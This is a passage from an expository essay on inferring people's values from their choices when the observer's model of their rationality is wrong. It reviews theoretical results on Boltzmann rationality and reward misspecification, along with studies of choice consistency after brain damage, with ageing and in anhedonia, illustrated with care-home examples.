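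An observer's mistakes about the consequences of actions have the same effect. Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid as their example, but a powered wheelchair that veers illustrates the same point. When its user steers right, the chair goes straight right or along one of the two adjacent diagonals, each with probability 1/3. Suppose he dislikes going straight right, at −1, and enjoys each diagonal, at 2. Steering right is then worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so he does it often. An observer who thinks the chair goes where he steers will infer that he likes going straight right, while one who knew about the veering would at least realise that his steering doesn't show whether he does.

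A false belief enters the mathematics at the same point, because a person plans based on the consequences she expects. If Dorothy thought she would have to pay for whatever she picked, an observer who assumed she knew the items were free would misread her choices, as did the observer who didn't know about the veering.

Skalse and Abate also asked what happens if the planner is right in general but the person's choice frequencies differ from it slightly. For any planner that turns similar rewards into similar behaviour, as the Boltzmann model does, they found no worst-case guarantee on the accuracy of the inferred reward. For example, a woman with β = 1 takes tea over coffee 50.25% of the time if she prefers tea by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if she prefers coffee by 0.01, so a shift of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out very small reward functions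 does not help, because a reward function can contain large numbers that do not affect the ranking.

That example is less alarming than the theorem, since a woman who barely cares which drink she gets loses little by getting the wrong one. It counts as a total failure in the theorem because Skalse and Abate's distance does not depend on how much is at stake for her overall. A more serious problem arises when people are nearly consistent. If a woman chooses tea 99% of the time, an observer who assumes β = 1 infers a preference of 4.6, and at 99.9% the observer infers 6.9. A difference of less than one percentage point, too small to measure over a few weeks of breakfasts, could therefore change whether the observer concludes that she would give up her tea for a longer visit from her son.

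### When small errors stay small

These results are all worst-case, so a single reward function can break a guarantee. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether such cases are likely to matter in practice.

They began with a negative result of their own, for tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any finite record of behaviour, they could construct an imaginary person who almost matches the assumed model in every situation but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is inexplicably drawn to exactly the recorded actions and not to slightly different ones, and they argue that real people are unlikely to be like this.

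Under extra conditions, they then proved a bound:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

Here θ* are the true reward parameters and θ̃ are the inferred ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the situations the person actually visits. This divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If a better model halves D, the bound on the error halves too.

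The first condition is that a single reward function fits best. The second, *strong log-concavity*, requires the fit to worsen at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values. Intuitively, if the assumed planner is nearly right, the true parameters must fit the behaviour almost as well as the best-fitting ones. The bound holds because parameters far from the best fit would do much worse.

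Skalse and Abate object to both conditions. They argue that several reward functions fit equally well in most real cases, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition because Hong and colleagues do not establish when to expect it. Hong and colleagues give a simple example where it fails. On a grid of nine squares, moving up is the best action when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, so the fit has two peaks. Skalse and Abate also reject squared distance as a measure of error, because two reward functions with tiny values can be very close together and still rank everything in opposite orders.

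The two sets of theorems are consistent with each other. In the exercise example, every pair of values with a + 0.89b = 1 fits the man's attendance equally well, so neither of Hong and colleagues' conditions holds. But if the observer already knows that b is 10, perhaps because the man has told someone how good he feels after the class, only a is unknown. The small error in γ that could have reversed the conclusion then leads the observer to infer that a is −7.9 instead of −8.

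Much therefore depends on whether an observer can narrow the possible values to a few unknowns without excluding the true ones, which is easy to get wrong. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared 526 formulas for what people value when they choose between two ways of dividing payoffs with a stranger. They point out that if a formula has no term for altruism, concern for the other person is mistaken for a dislike of inequality. The resulting estimates can be stable but misleading. Something similar would have happened with Anna, who wanted company, if her carers had kept ranking only the objects on the table.

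Hong and colleagues' 2022 experiments give limited support to their optimism. They simulated short-sighted people, people who overrated their control over events, and beginners still learning a task. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed policy approached the real one. However, each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad. In the human test, Hong and colleagues improved the model by mixing in a policy learned from the players' own games, which is a more direct source of information than a general theory of human bias.

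Their bound can also be too loose to use. For a person whose γ is misjudged, they show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) / ((1 − assumed γ)(1 − real γ)).

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.98 mistaken for 0.97, the bound is about 67. For comparison, the divergence between choosing tea 88% of the time and choosing it 62% of the time is 0.17. The bound holds, but it rules out very little for people who look far ahead.

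### Why β matters when choices are few

With unlimited data, a wrong value for the rationality parameter β changes only the scale of the inferred values. But carers usually have only a few observed choices and some prior opinion about what the person values, so β also determines how much weight the choices get relative to that opinion.

Ghosal and colleagues proved three propositions about the effect of assuming the wrong rationality level, β. The first is that if a person never errs, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which is harmless if the candidate reward functions differ only in which option gets which value. If they can also differ in how large the values are, the true reward function may not fit best. For example, if a man always takes tea, an enormous preference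 for tea fits his choices better than a modest one, even if his true preference is modest.

The second proposition is that the observer grows more confident as the assumed β rises, because it concentrates its belief on fewer reward functions. At β = 0 it learns nothing from any choice. The third is that when a person chooses badly, the probability of that choice under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If one of two options is worse by 1 unit of reward and she picks it, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. An observer who assumes β = 5 will therefore treat a single mistake as near-proof against her true reward function.

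Suppose carers are 90% sure that a woman prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit, and that otherwise she prefers coffee by 1 unit. She does prefer tea, but her β is 0.5, so she takes coffee 38% of the time. In three choices, she will take coffee at least twice about 32% of the time. If she takes it exactly twice, carers who assume the correct β lower the probability that she prefers tea from 90% to 85%. Carers who assume β = 5 lower it to 6% and start bringing her coffee.

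Ghosal and colleagues conclude that an observer who cannot estimate β well should err on the low side. In their 2022 simulations, a program inferred what simulated people wanted from five pieces of feedback on small grids. Overestimating how reliable those people were led to poor decisions, while underestimating it did much less damage.

That advice is less safe when the observer starts with a strong opinion. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a low β does no harm when the person is perfectly rational, but they assume an observer who initially finds all reward functions equally likely. Suppose the carers are wrong that the woman prefers tea, and she reliably chooses coffee, three times out of three. An observer who assumes β = 0.1 still gives tea an 87% probability. Treating her choices as mostly noise keeps the observer from reading too much into them, but it also leaves the estimate close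 to what other people already believed about her.

Setting β too low can also lead an observer to ask the wrong questions. Ghosal and colleagues had a program request either a demonstration of a whole task or a comparison between two outcomes. Demonstrations were more informative when the simulated person was reliable. Comparisons were more informative when the person was unreliable, because they leave fewer ways to give an uninformative answer. In one test, people were ten times as reliable in comparisons as the program assumed, and its results suffered mainly because it chose its questions badly.

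Adjusting β can make up for some biases but not others. In the simulations, fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they overrated their chances of a good outcome. In a study with seven real users, fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made no difference to what the program learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

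Even an observer who knows β exactly has to pay for a low one in extra observations. Suppose a carer wants to know whether a woman really prefers tea to coffee or picks at random. A common standard allows a 5% risk of finding a preference where none exists and asks for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If she takes her preferred drink with probability p, the number of choices needed is roughly

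n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

At 88% reliability, which corresponds to β = 2 and a value difference of 1, the formula gives 11 choices. An exact calculation gives 12, with the same drink chosen at least 10 times. At 62% reliability, which corresponds to β = 0.5 and the same value difference, the formula gives about 130. If the woman chooses once a day at breakfast, the first carer needs less than two weeks and the second more than four months, by which time her tastes or her condition may have changed.

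### What a known bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that when the observer knows exactly how a person is irrational, choices made more rationally often don't reveal more about what that person wants.

One of the paper's simulations has a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two other cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about that preference. A driver who plans only a few moments ahead does the same if she cares little about speed, but swings off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. An observer needed 1.39 units of information to identify the right set of preferences out of four. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead provided 0.004 units, and watching the one who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70.

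Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A man who prefers tea and never errs takes it every time, however strong his preference. If his errors instead follow the Boltzmann formula, he takes tea more often the more he prefers it, so an observer who knows his β can work out how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases an observer can learn everything about a person's rewards from Boltzmann-rational choices but nothing from perfectly rational ones.

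They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated tasks. A fully informed observer learned more from seven of the eight, at their most favourable strength, than from perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Extreme versions of the biases often made inference harder.

The advantage disappears when the observer assumes the wrong planner. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps she considers. An observer who takes her to be Boltzmann-rational assumes she weighed both, and concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Across the random tasks, treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the observer's initial guess.

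An approximate account of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Observers who knew the kind of irrationality but misjudged its strength frequently did better than those who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. So did observers who knew a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. This is encouraging for a carer who knows what sort of difficulty a patient has but not how severe it is. However, Chan and colleagues' simulated people each had one bias that followed an exact formula, while a real patient may have several that interact.

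### Replacing the noise model with a limit

An observer could also infer values without describing how the person errs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes assuming only a limit on how much people lose through their mistakes. The observer keeps every reward function under which the observed behaviour is within that limit of the best possible.

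Suppose tea and coffee have values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and a woman takes tea 88% of the time. If coffee is better by d, she loses an average of 0.88d per choice, and if tea is better by d, she loses 0.12d. Her carers are willing to assume only that she loses at most 0.2 on average. Coffee can then be better by at most 0.23, while tea can be better by any amount up to 1. This rules out a strong preference for coffee without assuming anything about whether her errors are random, but she could still prefer either drink.

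Kim and colleagues designed their method for several people who pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill. Each person's behaviour rules out some reward functions, and the observer keeps the ones that nobody's behaviour rules out. They compared this method with a standard one that gives each person a separate β. Such methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including common mistakes. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which their own method gets arbitrarily close to the right answer while the standard method's error stays above a fixed amount.

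Like Ng and Russell's first algorithms, the method cannot by itself rule out that a person values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues need extra rules to exclude such answers. Somebody also has to set the limit, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour. The observer learns little if the limit is too generous. If it is too strict, the method can discard the person's true values. This might happen to a woman whose illness has advanced since her carers last judged how well she chooses.

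## What illness, injury and ageing do to choice

The simplest assumption about a woman with an advancing illness is that she wants the same things as before but chooses them less reliably. In the Boltzmann model, her reward function is unchanged and her β has fallen, so her carers could compensate by observing more choices. But the illness may instead consistently bias her choices towards the nearest item, the quickest reward or whatever she took yesterday. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two effects in people with brain injuries, in older adults and, much less often, in people with dementia.

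### A test that needs no knowledge of values

Economists can check whether a person's choices could come from stable values without knowing what those values are. Suppose a man buys fruit on two days. On the first day apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, and he buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On the second day the prices are reversed, and he buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. He spends 10 each time.

On the first day, the second day's basket would have cost him 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. He could have bought it and had money left over, so he seems to prefer the first day's basket. On the second day, the first day's basket would also have cost 8, so he seems to prefer the second day's basket. If more fruit is always better, no reward function fits both purchases.

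The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including cycles in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the one necessary and sufficient condition for choices to be consistent with maximising value.

Economists measure how severe such contradictions are with an efficiency index devised by Sydney Afriat. Suppose we count the man as preferring what he bought only to baskets that cost less than some fraction of what he spent. With a fraction of 0.9, the contradiction remains, because 8 is less than 90% of the 10 he spent. At 0.8 it disappears, so his index is 0.8. Perfectly consistent choices score 1. Choi, Kariv and colleagues explain that the shortfall from 1, here 0.2, is an upper bound on the share of income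 a person wastes through inconsistency.

The test also works without prices. In *GARP for Kids*, the participant picks from fixed sets of bundles, and the only assumption is that more is better. If a child picks bundle A over a bundle that contains more than B, she must prefer A to B. If she also picks B over a bundle that contains more than A, she has contradicted herself. The assumption may not hold in a hospital or care home, where someone who is full or has trouble swallowing may well want less.

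When two of a person's choices contradict each other, the contradiction alone doesn't show which one was the mistake. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* introduces an index that scores each choice separately, for use with healthy people in a brain scanner. Studies of patients have mostly given each person a single score.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

The *ventromedial frontal lobe* is the lower, inner part of the front of the brain. Its activity rises and falls with how much people value what they are offered, so damage there could plausibly disrupt choice. Camille and colleagues found that people with such damage were more likely than others to violate GARP when choosing between real foods.

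That result followed a simpler experiment by Fellows and Farah in 2007, in which people with the same kind of damage chose between famous people, colours and foods, two at a time. Their choices formed cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, more often than those of people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows repeated the experiment in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (2012), with 15 ventromedial patients, 8 patients with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. Each chose between all 66 pairs of 12 items in five categories, including vegetables, landscapes and puppies. The ventromedial group again chose least consistently, although it took no longer to decide.

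The same people also judged which of two faces was older, which line was longer and which blue was purer. The groups did not differ significantly on these questions. The ventromedial patients averaged 3 more errors per category on preference questions than on perception questions, compared with 1.1 more for healthy people. Both kinds of question used much the same equipment, so poor eyesight or poor hand control is unlikely to explain the whole result.

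These experiments counted circular choices, but a count cannot distinguish unstable preferences from circular ones. Suppose a woman likes A best, then B, then C, but in any pair she takes the one she likes more only 70% of the time. If she chooses once from each pair, her choices will be circular 21% of the time, even though her preferences are not.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, got round this by repeating each choice 15 times. They assumed that a person always acts on some ranking but that the ranking may change from one choice to the next. If she ranks A above B 90% of the time, and B above C 90% of the time, then she must hold both views at once at least 80% of the time, and whenever she does, she ranks A above C. In general,

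P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

A woman who reliably chose A over B, B over C and C over A would break this limit. If she chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 10% of the time, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people, using artworks, chocolate brands and gambles. None of the 39 tests in the ventromedial group showed a significant violation, while five of the 60 tests in healthy people did, four of them for gambles. But in a separate set of pairs that each person saw only once, the ventromedial patients went against their own overall ranking in 9.9% of choices, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. Patients with other frontal damage did so in 9.1%, which casts doubt on the earlier finding that the problem is specific to the ventromedial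 region.

This is the best evidence for "the same values with more noise", but it is weaker than it looks. The test can rule out consistently circular preferences, but it can't establish that a person has any preferences at all. Yu and colleagues point out that only 5% of all possible sets of percentages satisfy their inequalities, but a woman who tossed a coin for every choice would satisfy them too, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1.

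The percentages themselves are more informative. One patient chose his or her favourite artwork over each of the others at least 93% of the time, too consistently to be chance. For another, the ten percentages for artworks ranged from 53% to 73%, close to what coin-tossing might produce over 15 repetitions. Yu and colleagues also fitted a model in which evidence for one option builds up, with random jitter, until it triggers a choice. The jitter was greater in the ventromedial group (0.12) than in healthy people (0.09), and nothing else in the model differed between groups.

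Lower reliability is therefore a fair first description of how this injury affects simple choices. However, Yu and colleagues picked artworks and chocolates that people like about equally, where the Boltzmann formula predicts the most mistakes, so their results don't show how well these patients choose when one option is much better. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of lesion studies, describes the effects on consistency as small and not always present.

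Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, found instead that brain damage made decisions more rational. They studied 17 people with medial prefrontal damage on one side of the brain and one person with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on the outcome. Healthy people let their previous bet sway the next one. Damage reduced such biases, an effect that noise alone would not produce.

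### Why orderly choices may not reflect values

A person can pass a consistency test without acting on her values. Suppose a carer always lays out the same items in the same order, and a woman always takes the one furthest to the left. Her choices give a perfect ranking of the items, but the ranking only reflects the order in which the carer laid them out. If the carer offers two items at a time and swaps their sides each time, the woman will take each item half the time. The Boltzmann formula with β = 0 then fits her choices between any two items, although none of those choices is random.

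Someone who follows a simple rule can also pass GARP, the economists' test of consistent choice. A man who spends all his money on apples, whatever they cost, never violates it, because he chooses as someone who cared only about apples would. He may buy them because he loves apples or because they are by the door. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that even this millimetre-long worm chooses its food as if maximising utility.

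Someone who chooses at random can also pass if the test is short. In the fruit example, the man contradicts himself only if he spends less than a third of his money on the cheaper fruit on both days. Someone who divided his money at random would do this one time in nine, so he would pass 89% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin to choose once between each pair of three items has a 75% chance of producing a consistent ranking. With five items, the chance falls to 12%. Researchers therefore compare people's scores with those of simulated random choosers, because a high score means little if most random choosers would pass the test.

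The procedure Dorothy went through has no such check within a session, because it produces a ranking no matter how she chooses. Her ranking stayed fairly stable across sessions, but a consistent habit can also produce a stable ranking.

Even a long test may be an unreliable measure of one person's rationality. Nitsch et al. (2022) describe a "sobering picture" of how well current methods measure rationality. Researchers can still detect a difference between groups with unreliable scores if the groups are large enough, but a clinician who wants to set β for one patient has only that patient's score.

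### Older adults and people with dementia

Chung, Tymula and Glimcher (2017), in *The Reduction of Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Gray Matter Volume*, gave a GARP test to healthy adults over 65, all of whom had scored at least 26 out of 30 on a standard screening test for dementia. As a group, they were less consistent than younger people. But among the older adults, age did not predict consistency, which suggests that a carer should not lower someone's assumed β just because they have got older. The people with more violations, and worse ones, had less grey matter in part of the prefrontal cortex, on the outer and lower side of the frontal lobe. This correlation was found by searching the whole brain, and it does not establish that losing tissue there causes inconsistency.

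A much larger study, *Sources of Lower Financial Decision-making Ability at Older Ages*, points to a decline with age. In a Dutch panel of more than 4,000 people, scores were significantly lower from the age of 63, with no sign that generational differences were the cause. Older participants also had more trouble entering a choice they had been told to make, a failure of execution, but allowing for this did not change the link between age and inconsistency.

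An older person's choices may suffer more when she has more to keep in mind. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) found in *Consistency in simple vs. complex choices by younger and older adults* that older adults were as consistent as younger ones when dividing a budget between two goods, but less consistent with three. Working memory and IQ scores correlated with consistency only in the three-good task. If memory load does matter, β depends on both the person and the task, and a carer may be able to raise it by offering fewer things at once.

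An earlier version of that study, *Consistency in Simple vs. Complex Choices over the Life Cycle*, found that the older adults relied more on simple rules of thumb, which helped them look consistent. This makes their consistency with two goods less reassuring, because they may have either used the rules as an easy way to choose what they wanted or stopped weighing the goods against each other.

Badham and Hamilton, in *Influences of Complexity on Decision Making in Young and Older Adults*, used a more direct measure, comparing people's choices between politicians, foods and medicines with the political, nutritional and medical preferences they had stated beforehand. The gap between young and older adults was about the same whether the information was simple or complex, and simpler information sometimes led to choices that matched those preferences less well. Offering fewer options may therefore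 help even if giving less information about each one does not.

Young adults are not a perfect standard for comparison either. Tentori et al. (2001) found that a larger share of students chose one of two options when a third was added, which should not happen if their preferences are consistent.

There is very little evidence on dementia, and nobody appears to have published a GARP test of people with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. The nearest result concerns the Allais paradox, a pair of gambling questions on which healthy people often contradict themselves. Many prefer a certain prize to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff, but switch to the riskier option when the chance of winning is reduced equally for both. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* reports that these patients did not show this contradiction,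 although they made risky choices in a second task.

One explanation is that healthy people anticipate how much they would regret gambling away a guaranteed prize, and that patients with this dementia do not. The patients would then be more consistent because anticipated regret, which used to matter to them, no longer affects their decisions. An observer who treated consistency as a sign of good judgment would trust their choices more after they became ill than before. According to the paper, a wider fault in how the patients process rewards may also have contributed.

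A GARP test would be hard to interpret in Alzheimer's disease because the person has to remember what the goods are, what they cost and what the researcher asked. Someone who forgets the prices halfway through can fail the test because her beliefs about them have changed, even if her preferences haven't.

### Changes that push choice in one direction

Some impairments make people choose the wrong thing in a predictable way. Vaidya and Fellows (2015), in *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, studied people's tendency to choose whatever they have looked at longest, even over something they rated higher. They compared 33 people with frontal damage and 27 healthy people. Damage to the upper inner part of the frontal lobes exaggerated the tendency, but damage to the lower inner (ventromedial) part did not. A patient with the exaggerated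 tendency may choose the item in the middle of the table every day because they look at it longest.

*Perseveration*, repeating an action after the reason for it has gone, can also look like a preference. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, people learned which actions brought which foods, then ate one of the foods until they had had enough of it. Patients with ventromedial damage learned the actions normally and rated the food's pleasantness normally after the meal, but they kept choosing the action for that food. A low β does not describe this well, because the choices were persistent. An observer who saw only the choices would infer that the patients still wanted the food, but their ratings contradicted that.

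*Impulsive* choice, which favours small rewards now over larger ones later, is modelled by the discount rate γ. The man with the exercise class went because −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. If an illness lowers his γ to 0.7, the total becomes −1 and he usually stays in his room. An observer who still assumes 0.9 will conclude that he enjoys the afternoons less or finds the exercises more painful. It is less clear which injuries have this effect. Yu and colleagues cite two studies. Sellitto and colleagues (2010) found steeper discounting after medial orbitofrontal damage, while Fellows and Farah (2005) concluded that ventromedial damage reduces how far ahead people look without changing how they discount rewards.

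*Neuroanatomy accounts for age-related changes in risk preferences* reports that older people tolerate less risk, and that the loss of grey matter in a region towards the back of the brain accounts for this better than age does. This could be a change in values, such as a stronger dislike of losing, but some of the apparent caution may be a preference for the option that is easier to understand. When researchers make the safe option more complicated to read, older adults no longer seem more cautious than younger ones about gains.

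*Apathy*, a loss of motivation to act, is easy to misread because the observer sees so little behaviour. Suppose a woman's enjoyment of drawing is worth 3 to her and the effort of getting started subtracts 1. With β = 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that she draws instead of sitting still. The chance falls to 27% if an illness raises the effort to 4, and also if the effort stays at 1 but her enjoyment drops to 0, so a carer who only leaves the pad on the table cannot tell which has changed. If the carer instead sets out the paper, puts a pen in her hand and sits down with her, so that starting takes no effort, she draws 95% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

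Some wrong choices are slips of movement rather than errors of judgment. A man with a tremor may touch the wrong picture on a screen 10% of the time. Unlike the mistakes in the Boltzmann model, such slips do not become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. An observer who assumes β = 1 and no slips will therefore never infer a preference stronger than ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, however strong the man's real preference is. Offering him pairs with an obvious answer would reveal the problem, since his mistakes on those are probably slips.

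### Weak reward or noisy choice

Psychiatrists face the same ambiguity with *anhedonia*, a reduced ability to feel pleasure that is one of the main symptoms of depression. A person with anhedonia may respond less to rewards because they are worth less to her, because she learns about them slowly, or because her choices are more random.

Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, tried to separate these explanations with data from 392 sessions of one task. Participants saw a cartoon face whose mouth appeared for a tenth of a second, and had to say whether the mouth was 11.5 or 13 millimetres long. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one length and 30% of the time for the other. People who respond to reward gradually come to favour the answer that is rewarded more often when they are unsure.

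In the model, a person keeps an estimate Q of what each answer is worth and updates it after each trial:

new Q = Q + ε(ρr − Q).

Here r is 1 if she was paid and 0 if not. The learning rate ε sets how fast the estimate moves, and the reward sensitivity ρ is how much a payment is worth to her. The two parameters affect long records differently. If an answer pays 75% of the time, her estimate settles around 0.75ρ whatever her learning rate, but it gets there sooner when ε is higher.

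People who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (ρ) but not a lower learning rate (ε). A low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on the brain's dopamine system, mainly lowered the learning rate. These results are tentative. A higher estimate of ρ could partly make up for a lower estimate of ε, and the two had a correlation of −0.41. When Huys and colleagues compared whole groups, such as depressed and healthy people, models that let either ρ or ε differ between groups were not clearly better than a model that assumed no difference.

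The third explanation is harder to exclude, because we can infer only the product of β and a difference in value from choices. Here that difference is ρ times the difference in how often the two answers paid, so the effect of reward on choice depends on β and ρ only through their product, βρ. Suppose the answers have paid 75% and 30% of the time and nothing else influences her choice. A woman with βρ = 4 then picks the better answer 86% of the time. If βρ falls to 2, she picks it 71% of the time, and we cannot tell whether ρ has halved because money matters less to her or β has halved because she chooses less reliably.

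Huys and colleagues acknowledge that β can substitute exactly for ρ. Their model leaves β out, so any loss of reliability in using rewards would show up as a loss of interest in them. The model also measures how strongly people follow the instructions, which is a partial safeguard because noise that affected every part of a decision should lower that measure too. But the task cannot separate anhedonia from noise that affects only how people weigh rewards.

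*Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* describes the same trade-off and adds that variable choices may be deliberate, because people have to try an option to find out what it is like. Later findings conflict. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression*, depressed people with more anhedonia learned more slowly and were more sensitive to outcomes, nearly the reverse of what Huys and colleagues found. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found no impairment in a game where people chose between three uncertain options. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* cites a meta-analysis in which depressed patients chose more randomly than healthy people by one method of pooling the data but not by another.

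The two explanations have different consequences for a carer. If a depressed man no longer enjoys music, playing it to him does little good until he recovers. If he enjoys it as much as ever but chooses erratically, he misses music he would have enjoyed each time his carers treat a stray refusal as his real preference. The table shows which part of the model each change affects and what an observer who overlooks the change may wrongly conclude.

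| Change in the person | Part of the model | Likely wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure fades, as in anhedonia | reward | she chooses carelessly |
| Starting takes more effort, as in some apathy | reward for the action, but not for its result | she no longer enjoys the activity |
| She cannot start without help | execution | she no longer enjoys the activity |
| She misunderstands or forgets what is on offer | beliefs | her tastes have changed |
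| She learns slowly from results | beliefs | rewards matter little to her |
| Her comparisons vary from one occasion to the next | β | she hardly cares which she gets |
| She takes small rewards now over larger ones later | discount rate | later outcomes have lost their value |
| She repeats an old choice after losing interest | execution | she still wants it |
| She takes whatever is on the left or catches her eye | execution | she prefers that item, or picks at random |
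| Her hand slips, or she says "yes" for "no" | execution | her preferences are weak or reversed |

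## What goes wrong when rationality changes during observation

A person's reliability can change while an observer is still collecting choices. The person may be clear-headed in the morning and confused by late afternoon, or may choose slightly less well each month. *Rationality drift* occurs when the observer assumes that the person's planner stays the same despite such changes. The observer then has to explain the change in behaviour some other way, and the obvious explanation is that the person now wants different things.

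### Fading preference or failing choice

Suppose a woman chose tea over coffee on 88% of mornings in spring but only 62% in autumn. Her log-odds of choosing tea fell from 2 to 0.5. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds equal β times the difference in value between the drinks, so she may care a quarter as much which drink she gets, her β may be a quarter of what it was, or both may have halved. An observer cannot tell which from her choices, just as an observer cannot distinguish anhedonia from noisy choice that way.

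Her carers need about 43 choices from each period, or six weeks of breakfasts, just to detect the fall by the same statistical standard as before.

Her other choices can help narrow down the cause. A fall in β shrinks the log-odds of all her choices by the same factor, whereas losing only her taste for tea leaves her choices between radio and television unchanged. A falling β also pulls every percentage towards 50% but never past it, so if she now takes tea on 30% of mornings, a lower β cannot be the whole explanation. She may have come to prefer coffee, or something else may have gone wrong, such as a habit of taking the nearer cup. But her choices cannot distinguish a falling β from a general loss of interest that shrinks every difference in value by the same factor.

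### Tea or company

The confusion does more damage when an observer compares answers from different times of day. For example, a man values a cup of tea at 1.0, an hour of company at 1.5, and going without either one at 0. His carers ask about tea at breakfast, when he is alert and his β is 2. They ask about company late in the afternoon, when he is tired and his β is 0.5. The log-odds of his saying yes are 2 × 1.0 = 2 for tea and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for company, so he says yes to tea 88% of the time and to company 68% of the time.

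An observer who assumes one constant β divides both numbers by it. With β = 2, the observer infers that tea is worth 1 and company 0.375; with β = 0.5, the inferred values are 4 and 1.5. The inferred value of tea is about 2.7 times that of company for any assumed β.

Suppose the home is short of staff on Sundays, so the carers can either bring him tea and leave or sit with him without tea. They follow the inferred values and bring the tea, although he would have preferred the company.

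The observer correctly inferred that he likes both tea and company. The mistake does no harm while the carers can provide both. It matters only when they must choose, because they then compare a strength of preference measured in the morning with one measured in the afternoon. The ranking reverses whenever β falls by a larger factor than the ratio of the two values. Company is worth 1.5 times as much to him as tea, so any afternoon β below 1.33 reverses the ranking.

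Skalse and Abate's theorem about β gives reason to expect this, since the policy ordering is safe only if the person's β is the same in every situation. They do not discuss tiredness, so treating "alert at breakfast" and "tired in the afternoon" as two situations is an inference from the theorem.

A thousand more answers to the same two questions would only confirm the 88% and the 68%. Several other accounts of the man also fit these percentages, and his carers can tell some of these accounts apart by asking each question at the other time of day. The table shows how often he would say yes, and how often he would choose company if he could have only one.

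| Explanation | Tea when tired | Company when alert | Company over tea when tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| His β falls from 2 to 0.5 when he is tired | 62% | 95% | 56% |
| Everything is worth a quarter as much to him when he is tired | 62% | 95% | 56% |
| Only company is worth less to him when he is tired | 88% | 95% | 22% |
| Company is worth little to him at any time | 88% | 68% | 22% |

If the third row is correct, what he wants has really changed, and carers who bring him tea on a Sunday afternoon are doing the right thing. Asking him to choose between the two on about 15 afternoons would usually be enough to distinguish this from a fall in β. No choice he makes can distinguish the first two rows from each other, but carers should bring him the same thing in either case.

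The carers could also ask both questions equally often at both times of day. He would then say yes to tea 75% of the time and to company 82% of the time. An observer that assumed a constant β would correctly rank company first, but would estimate its value at 1.3 times that of tea instead of the true 1.5 times. Balancing the questions works because he returns to both states every day. It would not work for someone in steady decline, who never returns to the earlier state.

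### Watching someone learn

A person's choices can also become more reliable. A new resident who has never tried the home's activities will choose poorly until she learns which ones she enjoys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, where an observer has to infer a learner's rewards from its actions alone.

They model the learner in two ways. A *no-regret* learner can make any mistakes at first, but her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, must shrink towards zero. A *Boltzmann-rational* learner has a fixed β and acts on estimates of her own values, and the total error in those estimates must grow more slowly than the number of choices she makes.

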